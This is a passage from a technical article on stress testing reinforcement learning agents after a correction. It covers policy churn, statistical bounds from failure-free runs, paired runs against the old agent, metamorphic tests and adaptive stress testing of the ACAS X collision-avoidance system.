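# Adversarial stress testing and falsification of a corrected reinforcement learning agent

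## Why ordinary test episodes miss what a correction broke

Adversarial stress testing of a reinforcement learning agent is a search, usually in simulation, for situations in which the agent fails. After someone corrects a fault in the agent, the search narrows to situations that the agent used to handle and no longer does. Most of the methods come from aviation and autonomous driving, where engineers have to find failures too rare to turn up in ordinary trials.

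### Agents, episodes and simulators

An agent is a program that repeatedly observes its surroundings and picks an action. The state is the situation at a given moment, such as where a robot is, how fast it is moving and who else is in the corridor. The policy is the rule that turns what the agent observes into an action. It is usually a neural network, a large formula with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In reinforcement learning, a training algorithm lets the agent act, scores the results with a number called the reward, and shifts the parameters towards behaviour that earns more of it. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end. For a robot that delivers parcels, an episode might start in the mail room and end when the parcel arrives, the robot hits something or time runs out.

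Testers mostly run episodes in a simulator, a program that computes the next state from the agent's action and chance. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) call the chance part disturbances, which include wind and the actions of pedestrians and other vehicles. A disturbance model gives each disturbance its probability in ordinary operation. A scenario is a starting state plus the disturbances that follow. An episode counts as a failure if it meets a written failure condition, such as "no delivery within ten minutes, or contact with a person". Ordinary testing draws scenarios from the disturbance model, runs the agent on each and counts the failures.

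### What else a correction changes

A correction is any change to a trained agent meant to remove a known fault. Retraining is the most common kind. In *Skill-Space Shooting for Autonomous Robot Policy Improvement* (2026), for example, a separate skill takes over where a robot's policy got stuck and tries to repair the situation. The policy then learns to imitate the successful repairs from training data that exclude its own mistaken actions. Engineers can also edit selected parameters directly or add a rule on top of the policy.

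None of these is as local as it sounds. A neural network has no separate entry for each state, so changing a parameter to fix behaviour in one state can also change behaviour in others. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) measured this effect in agents learning Atari video games by comparing the preferred action in each of many states before and after a single training update. In a typical run, the preferred action changed in about 10% of states, although an update in the simpler of their two agents used only 32 recorded moves. When they asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates a change of that size would take, the median guess was 1,000. The effect was much smaller when they trained only a linear function in place of the deep network, which suggests that the shared parameters are responsible.

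A changed action isn't necessarily a failure, though. Late in training on Pong, each update still changed the preferred action in about 5% of states even though the score had stopped moving, so most of those changes can't have done lasting harm. Schaul and colleagues also studied agents that were still being trained, and a finished agent corrected with a few careful updates may well change less. Their figures roughly indicate how widely the effects of one update can spread, but not how much the update breaks.

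*AeroRSI* (2026), a paper on drones that follow spoken or written directions, describes how training only on repairs makes a policy drift in states that need no repair. Repairs contain many turns, so the policy learns to turn during the rest of the flight as well. The remedy is to mix in states from successful flights and train the policy to keep its existing behavior in them.

The agent's own actions also determine which states it visits, and so which states supply training data. Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, divide a task into states close to the start and states far from it, which the agent can reach only by getting through the close ones. While retraining concentrates on the close states, behaviour in the far ones gets worse unnoticed. In one experiment, a simulated robot arm had to complete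 four jobs in a row, starting with a policy that had already mastered the last two. Ordinary retraining on the whole sequence did about as well as training from scratch, because the old skills were no longer any help by the time the arm reached those two jobs. When retraining included a penalty for departing from the old policy on stored examples, the arm completed all four jobs 80% of the time.

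A penalty of that kind protects the sort of states that someone thought to store. Adding a rule changes where the agent goes, even though it leaves every parameter unchanged. For example, a robot that drives more slowly reaches the lift later and meets different people there.

### The doorway

Engineers might retrain a simulated delivery robot to slow down near people because it used to pass them too fast. The retraining works, but it takes place mostly in corridors, where people walk by and the robot can speed up again. When someone stands still in a doorway, the corrected agent slows, stops, and never starts again, whereas the old agent would edge through the gap and deliver the parcel. A doorway with a person standing in it is a broken state, meaning that the old agent succeeds from there and the corrected agent fails. The exact test needs more care, since both agents may succeed on some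 tries and fail on others.

Suppose the robot gets stuck in 1 of 20,000 ordinary episodes. If p is the chance of failure in one episode, the probability that n independent episodes contain no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 1,000 episodes that is 0.951, so the engineers have about a 4.9% chance of seeing the robot stuck at least once. Over 20,000 episodes they should expect one failure on average, but there is still a 37% chance that they see none. They need about 60,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

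The engineers don't know p, but they can use a clean record to put an upper bound on it. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive this bound for small medical trials in which no patient suffers the side effect in question. The bound is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). The natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3, so the bound is close to 3/n unless n is small. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend 3/n to surgeons who report a series of more than 30 patients without complications.

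For the robot, 1,000 episodes without a failure support the claim that it fails in fewer than 3 of 1,000. That claim is true despite the doorway failure, which is sixty times rarer than the bound. The rule also assumes that the episodes are independent and come from ordinary operation, so a thousand runs from the same twenty starting states are much weaker evidence.

In the RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock applied the same arithmetic to cars. Human drivers in the United States cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that autonomous vehicles cause no more than that, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatal crash. This would take 100 vehicles about 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. Google's test cars had covered 1.3 million miles by then. More recently, the IIHS, a US road-safety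 institute, cited company figures for Waymo in 2024 that add up to about 39 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. But a correction somewhat changes how a system drives, so it is doubtful how many of the miles driven before the correction still count as evidence.

Simulated deliveries are much quicker to run than real ones. If each takes ten seconds of computing, one processor can run 60,000 in about a week, and many processors can do it in an afternoon. Brute force would therefore probably be enough for the doorway. But the number of episodes needed grows in proportion to the rarity of the failure, so brute force becomes impractical for rarer failures. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) give 1/ε as the minimum number of episodes needed to be confident that a failure rate is below ε, and they found that testing some trained agents with random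 episodes took more computing than training them.

### How averages hide breaks

Breaks can also go unnoticed when they occur in the test set. Suppose the same robot's old agent fails in 60 of 10,000 scenarios, and another correction fixes 40 of these but breaks 5 that used to go well. Failures drop from 60 to 25, and the success rate rises from 99.40% to 99.75%. No one could tell from these totals that 5 scenarios broke. To find them, someone has to run both agents on the same scenarios and compare the results one by one. Even then, a small sample can miss them. A random 1,000 of these scenarios would contain none of the 5 breaks about 59% of the time.

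The average failure rate counts all failures equally. If they are equally bad, it is hard to argue against a correction that makes the robot fail less often, and the 5 new failures can be fixed next. But if the 40 earlier failures were late parcels and the 5 new ones are blocked fire exits, few building managers would accept the trade, and they can't refuse it if they don't know about it.

*An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (2025), which counts repaired and broken cases separately, describes attempts to rule out every break on both training and test data. Very few repairs survived, sometimes one and sometimes none. According to the report, suppressing breaks on unknown data is also inherently difficult because repair can work only on known data.

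*Kintsugi* (2026) accepts a correction to a robot policy only if it improves the target and there is evidence that protected cases have not got worse. The policy is a readable knowledge base, and corrections are edits to it. Some candidate edits solved one test run of an assembly task but broke another, so the procedure rejected them. *Anatomy of a Closed-Loop Collapse* (2026) tests a repaired robot policy that is a compressed copy of a larger one. Equal success rates can hide a policy that is still faulty, so the tests also added fixed offsets to the commands of both policies and checked that their success rates fell similarly as the offsets grew. Both checks are sensible, but they cover only the cases that somebody chose to include.

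### Three aims of a search

Testers can choose scenarios deliberately instead of drawing more ordinary episodes. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) distinguish three purposes for such testing in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*. Here, x denotes a scenario's disturbances and p(x) their probability under the disturbance model.

- **Finding any failure**, which they call falsification: find some x for which the system violates its requirement. One example is enough, and its probability plays no part.
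- **Finding the likeliest failure:** among all x that end in failure, find the one with the highest p(x).
- **Estimating how often failure occurs:** compute the probability that an x drawn from the disturbance model ends in failure.

For the delivery robot, the three can give very different answers. A search for any failure might return a dozen people surrounding the robot, in which case no agent could have delivered the parcel. Lee and colleagues note that an oncoming driver can always swerve into a car's lane at the last moment, so failures are nearly always reachable, and a tester needs probability to tell which ones deserve attention. A search for the most likely failure should instead return one person standing in one doorway. Neither search gives the total failure probability of 1 in 20,000, which is needed to decide on release. The most likely failure may account for only a small part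 of that total if there are thousands of slightly less likely ones.

Falsification methods also tend to settle on a single failure and leave other kinds unexplored, according to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024). *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) argues for first estimating where failures lie and how probable they are, because this also produces example failures, including the most likely one. That is true, but an engineer who wants one reproducible failure to debug doesn't need the whole distribution.

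### From random encounters to directed search

The idea of letting an algorithm choose the tests is more than thirty years old. In *Test and evaluation by genetic algorithms*, Schultz, Grefenstette and De Jong (1993) ran an autonomous vehicle's control software in a simulator and injected faults. They used a genetic algorithm, which keeps and recombines the most promising candidates so far, to search for combinations of faults that made the controller do something noteworthy.

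Aviation relied for a long time on random simulation. To compare two collision-avoidance systems, engineers could generate aircraft encounters with one system and replay them on the other. Lee and colleagues trace this procedure to work from 2013 and criticise it because failures are rare, and failures that occur in only one of the two systems are even rarer. In 2015, Lee and several co-authors had introduced adaptive stress testing, which uses reinforcement learning to search for the most likely path to failure. They used it on prototypes of ACAS X, the successor to the system that warns airliners of an impending collision, and also compared ACAS X with that older system. By 2018, researchers had applied the method to autonomous cars.

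Control engineers had meanwhile developed falsification tools, which search for failures by minimising a numerical measure of how far a run is from violating a requirement. One of the best known, S-TaLiRo, dates from 2011. A yearly competition has compared such tools since 2017. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) lists eight entrants for this year, including a newcomer that uses reinforcement learning to guide its search. The benchmarks include a car's automatic transmission, the ground-collision avoidance of an F-16 fighter and a neural network that controls a levitating magnet. Each tests a single model against written requirements, so the competition does not test whether a tool can find what went wrong between one version of a system and the next.

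## How to tell that the correction caused a failure

When a search finds a scenario in which the corrected agent fails, the correction may not be the cause. The old agent might have failed there too, or perhaps no agent could have succeeded. Unlike people who test a single system, testers of a corrected agent can usually run the old agent in the same scenario.

### Broken states

A state is broken if only the corrected agent fails from it. An agent is deterministic if it always picks the same action in the same state. If both agents are deterministic and the environment involves no chance, running each agent once from a state shows whether that state is broken.

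When disturbances are random, the definition has to use probabilities. Let F_old(s) and F_new(s) be the probabilities that the old and the corrected agent fail when they start in state s. The state is broken if F_new(s) − F_old(s) exceeds a margin that the testers chose beforehand. In the doorway, the old robot might fail in 2% of tries and the corrected one in 97%, a difference that exceeds any sensible margin. When the difference is smaller, the choice of margin matters more, and it should depend on how much harm the failure does. A five-point increase in the failure rate may be acceptable for late parcels but not for collisions.

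*Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations* (Eniser, Gros and colleagues, 2022) similarly defines a bug as a state from which a policy fails more often than the best possible policy would. Nobody knows the best policy, but the old agent is available to run. Since the old agent can't do better than the best policy, every broken state is also a bug by that paper's definition. A bug need not be a broken state, because the old and corrected agents may handle it equally badly.

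### Paired runs

In a paired run, both agents start in the same state and the simulator uses the same random numbers for both. Otherwise one may fail only because it had worse luck. Setting the same seed, the number from which a simulator generates all its random numbers, isn't always enough. If the slower robot meets one more person, the simulator draws an extra number for that person, and every later number is used for something different than in the other run. Tying each random number to a source and a time step, such as "second lift, step 40", avoids this.

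Eniser and colleagues call a failure a seed-bug if another policy would have succeeded with the same random numbers. A paired run in which only the corrected agent fails is therefore a seed-bug. It doesn't prove that the agent decides badly in that state, because the same decision may be the better one with most other random numbers. For example, a robot that avoids a usually crowded corridor will fail when the corridor is empty and the detour is blocked.

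This kind of false alarm was rare in LunarLander, a game in which the agent lands a spacecraft. There, 98% of the seed-bugs that their method reported were real bugs. Missed bugs were a bigger problem. In a simplified highway game, where they could compute the right answer, the test states contained 589 bugs on average, but trying one seed per state could reveal only about 80 seed-bugs.

So a state needs several pairs, and how many depends on the size of the difference. Say the old agent fails in 10% of episodes from some state and the corrected agent in 15%. With separate random numbers, testers need about 540 runs of each agent for an 80% chance of detecting the increase, if they accept a 5% risk of a false alarm. (An increase from 10% to 30% takes fewer than 50.)

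Comparing the agents in pairs can require far fewer episodes. Testers can ignore the pairs in which both agents had the same result. If the correction made no difference to the failure rate, each remaining pair would be equally likely to favor either agent, and the chance that five such pairs would all favor the old agent would be 1 in 32. If the corrected agent fails wherever the old agent did and in another 5% of episodes, about 135 pairs give an 80% chance of seeing at least five pairs in which only the corrected agent fails. The reduction in episodes is smaller if the correction also prevents some of the old agent's failures.

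A search makes false alarms more likely because it tries thousands of states and keeps the ones where the agent failed. If the correction causes no failures in 1,000 states, but each carries a 5% risk of a false alarm, the correction will wrongly appear to cause failures in about 50 of them. Testers should therefore rerun each state the search keeps with new random numbers and count only the new runs.

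Ordinary software has a similar problem. In *Controlled Update of Software Components*, Groš, Kovačević and colleagues (2021) sent the same requests to two copies of a web application and compared the responses. The method is meant to catch bugs that a patch to one copy introduces. Both copies first run unpatched, to show which differences arise by chance, such as random session tokens. An equivalent check for agents is to run the old agent against itself with different random numbers and see how often it appears to have broken even though it hasn't changed. Groš and colleagues also warn that a difference may be the intended effect of the patch, and they expect the method to work less well the more behaviour a patch changes. This is a good reason to compare whether the agents failed rather than whether they acted differently.

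### A bound from changed actions

Differences in actions are still useful, because they limit how much a correction can have broken. Suppose both agents are deterministic and share a starting state and random numbers. If they choose the same action in the first state, the same disturbance follows and they arrive in the same second state. This repeats at every step, so the two runs are identical until they reach a changed-action state, in which the corrected agent chooses a different action from the old one. If the old agent's run contains no such state, the corrected agent's run is the same from start to end and has the same result. Therefore:

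P(broken episode) ≤ P(the old agent visits a changed-action state)

Here, an episode is broken if the old agent succeeds and the corrected agent fails with the same start and random numbers. Suppose engineers have logs of 100,000 ordinary episodes of the old agent. They can feed the logged observations to the corrected agent and note where it would have acted differently. If this happens in 200 episodes, then at most about 0.2% of ordinary episodes are broken, or 0.23% with an allowance for sampling error. If the old agent failed in 30 of the 200, only the other 170 can be broken. Engineers who also logged the random numbers can rerun those 170 with the corrected agent and count how many fail. If the corrected agent would not have acted differently in any logged episode, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 0.003% on the share of broken episodes.

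If the agent has memory, the engineers have to feed it each log from the beginning, so that its memory contains what it would have contained in a real run.

The bound works well for a correction that rarely makes a difference, such as a rule against entering a lift whose doors are closing. It is useless for the doorway case, because the retrained robot slows down near people and meets people on most deliveries. If 60% of the logged deliveries contain a changed action, the bound is 60%, although the robot gets stuck in only 1 of 20,000. Continuous actions make the problem worse, because almost any retraining will change the steering angle by a hundredth of a degree in every state. If testers ignore such tiny differences, the two runs are no longer identical and the proof doesn't hold.

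Even small disagreements between two policies add up quickly over a long episode. *Soft policy optimization using dual-track advantage estimator* (2020) shows that if two policies disagree with probability at most κ at each step, independently of the other steps, they agree up to step t with probability at least (1 − κ)ᵗ. For κ = 1% and 500 steps, this lower bound is only 0.7%. At the 10% disagreement that Schaul and colleagues measured after a single training update, it falls to 0.5% after just 50 steps. But many changed actions do no harm, as with their Pong agents, so a low bound isn't evidence of damage.

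### How much a changed action matters

Research on training algorithms uses the same argument, because an algorithm that improves a policy through small updates has to limit how much worse each update can make it. A proof in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) runs two policies from the same random seed and traces the error to the steps at which they disagree. The argument also covers agents that choose actions at random, as long as both use the same random numbers. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) applies the idea to a real environment and a learned model of it. It shows that the probability that two runs have separated is at most the sum of the average disagreements at each step so far. Engineers whose logs come from an imperfect simulator would have to add a sum of this kind to the changed-action bound.

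Some bounds use the largest disagreement in any state. *Configurable Markov Decision Processes* (2018) points out that states the agent hardly ever visits can make these bounds very large. According to *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016), an average disagreement is enough. In *Dual Policy Iteration* (2018), if the average disagreement over the old policy's states is β, the distributions of visited states differ by at most 2β/(1 − γ), where the discount factor γ is a number just below 1 that gives later steps less weight. For γ = 0.99 and β = 0.1%, this limit is 0.2, a tenth of the largest possible difference, which is 2.

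These are all upper limits, whereas the performance difference lemma gives the exact change. *Generalized Policy Improvement Algorithms with Theoretically Supported Sample Reuse* (2022) has it in this form:

J(π′) − J(π) = E[A(s, a)] / (1 − γ)

J is the expected discounted reward of a policy, π is the old policy and π′ is the new one. The average is over the states that the new policy visits and the actions it takes there. The advantage A(s, a) is how much the old policy would gain or lose by taking action a once in state s and then continuing as usual. If the old policy is deterministic and would have taken a anyway, the advantage is zero. The whole change in performance therefore comes from states where the new agent acts differently, and it depends on how often the new agent visits them and how much the different action gains or loses there.

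*Dual Approximation Policy Optimization* (2024) also gives a version that averages over the old policy's states, which suits engineers who have the old agent's logs. From each changed-action state in the logs, they run the corrected agent twice, once after its own action and once after the old agent's. They add up the differences in failures and divide by the number of logged episodes. With enough repeats, this gives the change in the failure rate. Because this is a net figure, it can hide breaks, as an average failure rate does.

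### Three checks on a candidate

A search that can put the agent in any state will find failures in states that never occur. Eniser and colleagues generate test states by having the agent take random actions, and a trained agent might never reach some of those states on its own. Testers should therefore check that a state is reachable, meaning that some ordinary start and some possible sequence of disturbances lead the corrected agent there. A failure in a state that only the old agent reaches can do no harm. A search that chooses only disturbances finds the path along with the failure. One example is differential adaptive stress testing, which looks for scenarios in which one system fails and another doesn't.

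Testers also need to know whether any policy could have succeeded. Eniser and colleagues used search and found that at least half of the LunarLander failures among their test states were unavoidable. If testers suspect a break, a success by the old agent shows that the failure was avoidable. If the old agent also fails, the failure isn't a break, but it may still be worth fixing if a better policy could avoid it.

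Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*, developed algorithms that search for such a policy. They tested them on problems like a truck that must not drive off the end of a line, and the algorithms took a fraction of a second on most states. But the algorithms need a model of the environment that they can search, and the policies were small networks. The same approach probably would not work for a delivery robot with cameras in a busy building.

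The remaining check is whether the old agent succeeds from the state, over enough pairs. The result depends on how far back the test begins. Suppose the corrected robot has already waited in the doorway for nine of its ten minutes. The old agent also fails from there, because one minute isn't enough to deliver the parcel, so the state doesn't count as broken. But the correction still caused the failure, and testers would see this if they started both agents a few minutes earlier.

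### Which action was at fault

A state can also be a bug long before the mistake happens. Jain and colleagues describe a car that accelerates towards a wall. Its state 27 steps earlier, when it turned a corner, is also a bug, because the car's policy crashes from there and another policy wouldn't.

They therefore define a fault as a single action, taken in a safe state, that can lead to an unsafe one. A state is safe if some policy can avoid failure from there whatever the random outcomes. A car going too fast to brake in time is already in an unsafe state, even though it hasn't crashed. In *Safety Debugging of Tree-Ensemble Action Policies in AI Planning*, Cascioli, Jain and colleagues also require the state to lie on a run of the tested policy, and they use the faults they find to repair that policy.

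Jain and colleagues locate faults by going backwards along a failed run and checking whether each state was still safe. One of their algorithms found at least one fault in 86% of the failed runs, and almost always just one. They also found that, for a considerable fraction of the bugs, changing a single decision would not have been enough to make the agent safe.

When testers find a fault in a corrected agent, they can check what the old agent would have done in the same state. If it would have acted differently, the correction introduced the fault. If it would have done the same, the fault is an old one, and the correction only led the agent to a state where it appears. For example, a robot corrected to move more slowly might reach the lift at a busier time and make a mistake there that the old robot would also have made, so undoing the correction would hide the mistake without fixing it.

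The definition suits crashes better than delays. Jain and colleagues count an agent as safe even if it goes round in circles forever, so the robot in the doorway would count as safe unless the failure condition included a time limit. With a limit of ten minutes, the robot leaves the safe region only when too little time remains to deliver the parcel. The last moment of waiting then counts as the fault, although the earlier waiting was just as pointless.

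Another difficulty is that there may be no policy that can rule out failure completely. Cascioli and colleagues give the example of crossing a road at the risk of being hit by a meteorite. If some risk is acceptable, a fault could instead be defined as an action after which no policy can keep the probability of failure below a set limit. They leave methods for finding such faults to future work.

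Without a model of the environment, testers can use the old agent as a rough substitute. They let the corrected agent run up to some step, then hand control to the old agent and see whether it succeeds. Repeating this with later handovers shows when the old agent can no longer rescue the episode. The actions just before that point are the ones to inspect, although a better agent might have rescued the episode later.

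### Metamorphic tests

The old agent isn't much help in the situations that prompted the correction, because it failed in them. Testers can still find bugs there with metamorphic tests, which software engineers use when they don't know the right output but do know how two outputs should be related. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025) gives the example of a program that computes factorials. Whatever it returns for n!, its result for (n + 1)! should be n + 1 times as large.

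Eniser and colleagues compare an agent's results in a harder and an easier scenario, and count it as a bug if the agent solves the harder one but fails the easier one. A scenario is easier than another if, for any policy that starts in the harder scenario, there is a policy for the easier one that succeeds whenever the first does, given the same random numbers. Removing a car from the road ahead makes a scenario easier in this sense, because the agent can still drive exactly as it would have with the car there. The agent's success in the harder scenario therefore proves that the easier one was solvable.

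The changes have to be small, because an agent that copes with heavy traffic will rarely crash on an empty road. In the highway game, the test found 553 of the 589 bugs on average. Eniser and colleagues designed the changes by hand. In *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* (2023), Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues derived them automatically for planning problems without randomness. Their tests found bugs much faster than tests that search for a better solution.

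Gross, Mazouni and colleagues applied the method to Cart Pole, a standard exercise in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, in *Gimitest* (July 2026), a paper on their testing tool of the same name. They moved the pole closer to upright to make scenarios easier, and found more than 100 cases in which the agent solved the original but failed the modified version. Some of these cases may be questionable, because a smaller angle is only certain to help if the speeds are small or change too. For example, a pole that leans left while swinging back to the right can be easier to balance than an upright pole swinging right at the same speed.

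Gross and colleagues tested one policy and had no earlier version to compare it with. Even in a corrected agent, finding a bug of this kind wouldn't by itself show that the correction caused it, because the old agent may have had the same bug. Testers would also have to run the old agent in the easier scenario. If the old agent succeeds there over enough pairs, the scenario starts in a broken state.

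## Adaptive stress testing of one agent and of two compared

Paired runs can confirm that a correction broke something, but testers first need a scenario to test. Adaptive stress testing (AST) finds scenarios by training a second agent, the adversary, to make the tested agent fail. The adversary controls disturbances, such as where people walk and when they stop in the delivery robot's building. It earns reward for causing failures but loses some for unlikely disturbances, which pushes it towards plausible failures.

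### The objective and the reward

Lee and colleagues state the goal as an optimisation problem. From a fixed starting state s₀, find the disturbances x₀, x₁, … that maximise the product

p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × p(x₂ | s₂) × …

on the condition that the episode ends in failure. Each factor is the probability, under the disturbance model, of one step's disturbance in the state that the episode has reached.

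Reinforcement learning maximises a sum of rewards, so it can't handle a product with a condition attached. Lee and colleagues therefore translate the problem into a reward:

- At each step before the end, the adversary receives log p(x | s), the logarithm of the disturbance's probability. This is zero for a certain event and more negative the less likely the event is.
- If the episode ends in failure, it receives a bonus, R_E.
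- If the episode ends without failure, it receives −d. The miss distance d says how close the episode came to failing.

For two aircraft, d can be the smallest distance between them. For the delivery robot, it could be the number of minutes left when the parcel arrived. Testers who have no such measure can use a large fixed penalty, but the search will usually take much longer because all harmless episodes then get the same penalty at the end.

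Adding the log-probabilities of the steps gives the log-probability of the whole scenario, because the log of a product is the sum of the logs. All failing scenarios earn the same bonus, so their total rewards differ only by their log-probabilities. The likelier failure therefore always scores higher, since a larger probability has a larger logarithm. This requires later steps to count as much as earlier ones, so Lee and colleagues set the discount factor to 1.

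The bonus must be large enough that failures score higher than harmless episodes, which are usually much more probable. The table gives made-up figures for the delivery robot.

| Scenario | Probability | Log-probability | Total with no bonus | Total with a bonus of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person in the doorway, robot stuck | 1 in 20,000 | −9.9 | −9.9 | 90.1 |
| Two people in the doorway, robot stuck | 1 in 1,000,000 | −13.8 | −13.8 | 86.2 |
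| Empty corridors, parcel delivered with 2 minutes left | 1 in 10 | −2.3 | −4.3 | −4.3 |

Without a bonus, the adversary's best choice is to leave the corridors empty. With any bonus above 5.6, its best choice is the single person in the doorway. Longer episodes tend to need a larger bonus, because each step adds another logarithm, which can widen the gap between an ordinary path and a failing one. Lee and colleagues say that the difference between bonus and penalty must be large enough. However, the last line of their derivation replaces the sum of logs with the product of probabilities and leaves the bonus and the penalty unchanged. The two expressions generally have the same maximum only if the bonus dominates.

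### Tree search over random seeds

Lee and colleagues tested a prototype of the collision-avoidance system ACAS X, a compiled program that kept its internal state hidden. Their adversary therefore picks a random seed at each step, and the simulator uses the seed to draw the disturbance. The adversary never reads the state or sets a disturbance directly. The simulator returns the disturbance's probability, the miss distance and whether a failure has occurred. The same seeds in the same order always produce the same run, so the list of seeds used so far can stand in for the hidden state. To return to an earlier state, the algorithm restarts the simulator and replays the seeds that led to it.

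The algorithm that picks the seeds is a form of Monte Carlo tree search. It builds a tree whose root is the starting state and whose branches are seeds. Each iteration runs one episode from start to end:

1. At every state already in the tree, the algorithm either draws a new seed or reuses one it has tried there. It draws a new one if it has tried fewer than k·N^α seeds in N visits. Lee and colleagues set k to 0.5 and α to 0.85, which allows about 25 seeds after 100 visits and about 320 after 2,000.
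2. If it reuses a seed, it takes the one with the highest value of Q + c·√(log N / n). Q is the average reward that followed when the algorithm chose this seed before, n is how often it has done so, and c is a constant. The square root is large for seeds with few tries, so the algorithm occasionally goes back to them.
3. When the episode reaches a state that isn't in the tree yet, the algorithm adds it and finishes the episode with random seeds.
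4. It then updates the averages along the path with the rewards that followed.

The algorithm usually finds the best path during the random part of an episode. The tree doesn't store that part, so the algorithm separately records the best seed list so far. Engineers can replay that list to reproduce the failure.

Consecutive seeds produce unrelated disturbances, so the algorithm can't fine-tune a promising one, for example by making a gust slightly stronger. It can only draw another. Random seeds also produce each disturbance only as often as it would ordinarily occur. A search with 2,000 iterations of up to 50 steps draws at most 100,000 disturbances, so a disturbance with a probability of 1 in a million has less than a 10% chance of appearing. The method is therefore good at combining fairly ordinary events into an unusual sequence, but poor at finding failures that need a single very rare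 event.

Another way to deal with a hidden state is to give the adversary a memory. In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) test a ship's collision avoidance with an adversary that directs several other ships. The adversary is a recurrent neural network, which uses information from earlier observations in later decisions. Once trained, it can be used in encounters with different starting positions, whereas a search tree is valid only for the start from which it was built.

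### Near-collisions with ACAS X

ACAS X monitors surrounding aircraft and instructs the pilot to climb, descend or hold a vertical speed, typically 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision. Lee and colleagues counted a near-collision when two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. They drew starting positions for pairs of aircraft from a statistical model based on US radar data, and chose a distribution in which conflicts were likely. The adversary controlled how the pilots flew when they weren't following an instruction. Nothing else was random. The sensors had no noise, and the pilots always obeyed, five seconds after a first instruction and three seconds after a later one.

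The search found near-collisions in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters, using 2,000 iterations per encounter, and in 25 of 100 encounters where three aircraft flew towards the same point, using 1,000 iterations per encounter. Neither figure is an accident rate, because the starting positions favoured conflict and the adversary chose what happened next. Where the search found no near-collision, the encounter might be safe, or a longer search might find one.

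For the developers, the scenarios were more useful than the counts. In one, two aircraft crossed in altitude after the first instruction but before the pilots reacted to it. The aircraft that had been told to climb then started climbing from below the other. In some of the three-aircraft encounters, each aircraft received contradictory messages from the other two. All three got the same instruction and kept closing in on one another without gaining vertical separation. The ACAS X team already knew about this problem, which can arise because the system coordinates aircraft in pairs. The search found it without any hint about where to look, which is good evidence that it can find real faults.

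In other scenarios, a pilot in level flight suddenly accelerated up or down towards an aircraft that was about to pass. Real pilots are less likely to do this because they get an earlier alert about nearby traffic, which the simulator did not include. Lee and colleagues concluded that these scenarios were even rarer than their model predicted. A search for the most likely failure can't correct errors in the disturbance model, and it may even pick out scenarios whose probability the model overstates.

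Lee and colleagues also compared the tree search with plain random sampling on the same 100 two-aircraft encounters, giving both the same computing time on a laptop. The tree search found more near-collisions the longer it ran, whereas random sampling found none. The comparison was somewhat unfavorable to random sampling, because it was limited to the same 100 starting positions. Larger studies of ACAS X used millions of different encounters, and in one dataset the probability of a near-collision was about 1 in 5,700 per encounter. Random sampling might therefore have found some near-collisions if it had used new starting positions.

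*Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) tested software that predicts an aircraft's trajectory. It compared AST with random sampling and with the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly shifts the sampling distribution towards the worst results so far. AST found more failures than either, and the failures were more severe and relatively more likely.

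### What the likeliest path leaves out

One of the two-aircraft near-collisions had a probability density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. A density isn't a probability, and its size depends on the number of steps and the units of measurement. Suppose the wind in each of 50 steps is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 10 metres per second. The density is 0.1 at each step, so every possible episode has a density of 10⁻⁵⁰, including the uneventful ones. If the wind is measured in kilometres per hour, the same episodes have a density of about 10⁻⁷⁸. Lipkis and Agogino warn in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* that people can easily mistake such values for evidence of exceptionally low risk. To get a probability, testers would have to add up the density over all similar failures, which AST doesn't collect.

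The choice of units can also affect the search. In the wind example, each further step lowers the adversary's reward by 2.3 if speed is in metres per second and by 3.6 if it is in kilometres per hour, so using kilometres per hour favours early failures more. If the density at each step were greater than 1, its logarithm would be positive and the adversary would gain by delaying the failure. Discrete events such as "a person stops in the doorway" avoid these problems because they have probabilities rather than densities. Testers who use continuous disturbances should be cautious about comparing the densities of failures that take different numbers of steps.

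Lipkis and Agogino also note that AST's best results are typically minor variations of one failure. This is a serious drawback when testing a corrected agent. If retraining made the delivery robot get stuck in doorways and miss closing lifts, a search could return ten versions of the doorway failure and never find the lift failure. The usual remedy is to run many searches from different starts, but each search starts from scratch, even if another has just found the same failure nearby.

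Their alternative is to train a single adversary from random starts, so that it learns which disturbance to choose in any state. They tried this on a toy problem in which gusts could push a landing aircraft off either side of the runway, and the adversary reproduced both failures. But it learns only the more likely failure from each start, so it will still miss the lift failure if the doorway failure is always more likely.

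### Searching two systems at once

To find out what a correction broke, engineers could run AST on the corrected agent and replay each failure with the old one. Lee and colleagues consider this better than replaying random scenarios, but they object that the search ignores how the old system behaves, so it may spend all its time on failures that both systems share.

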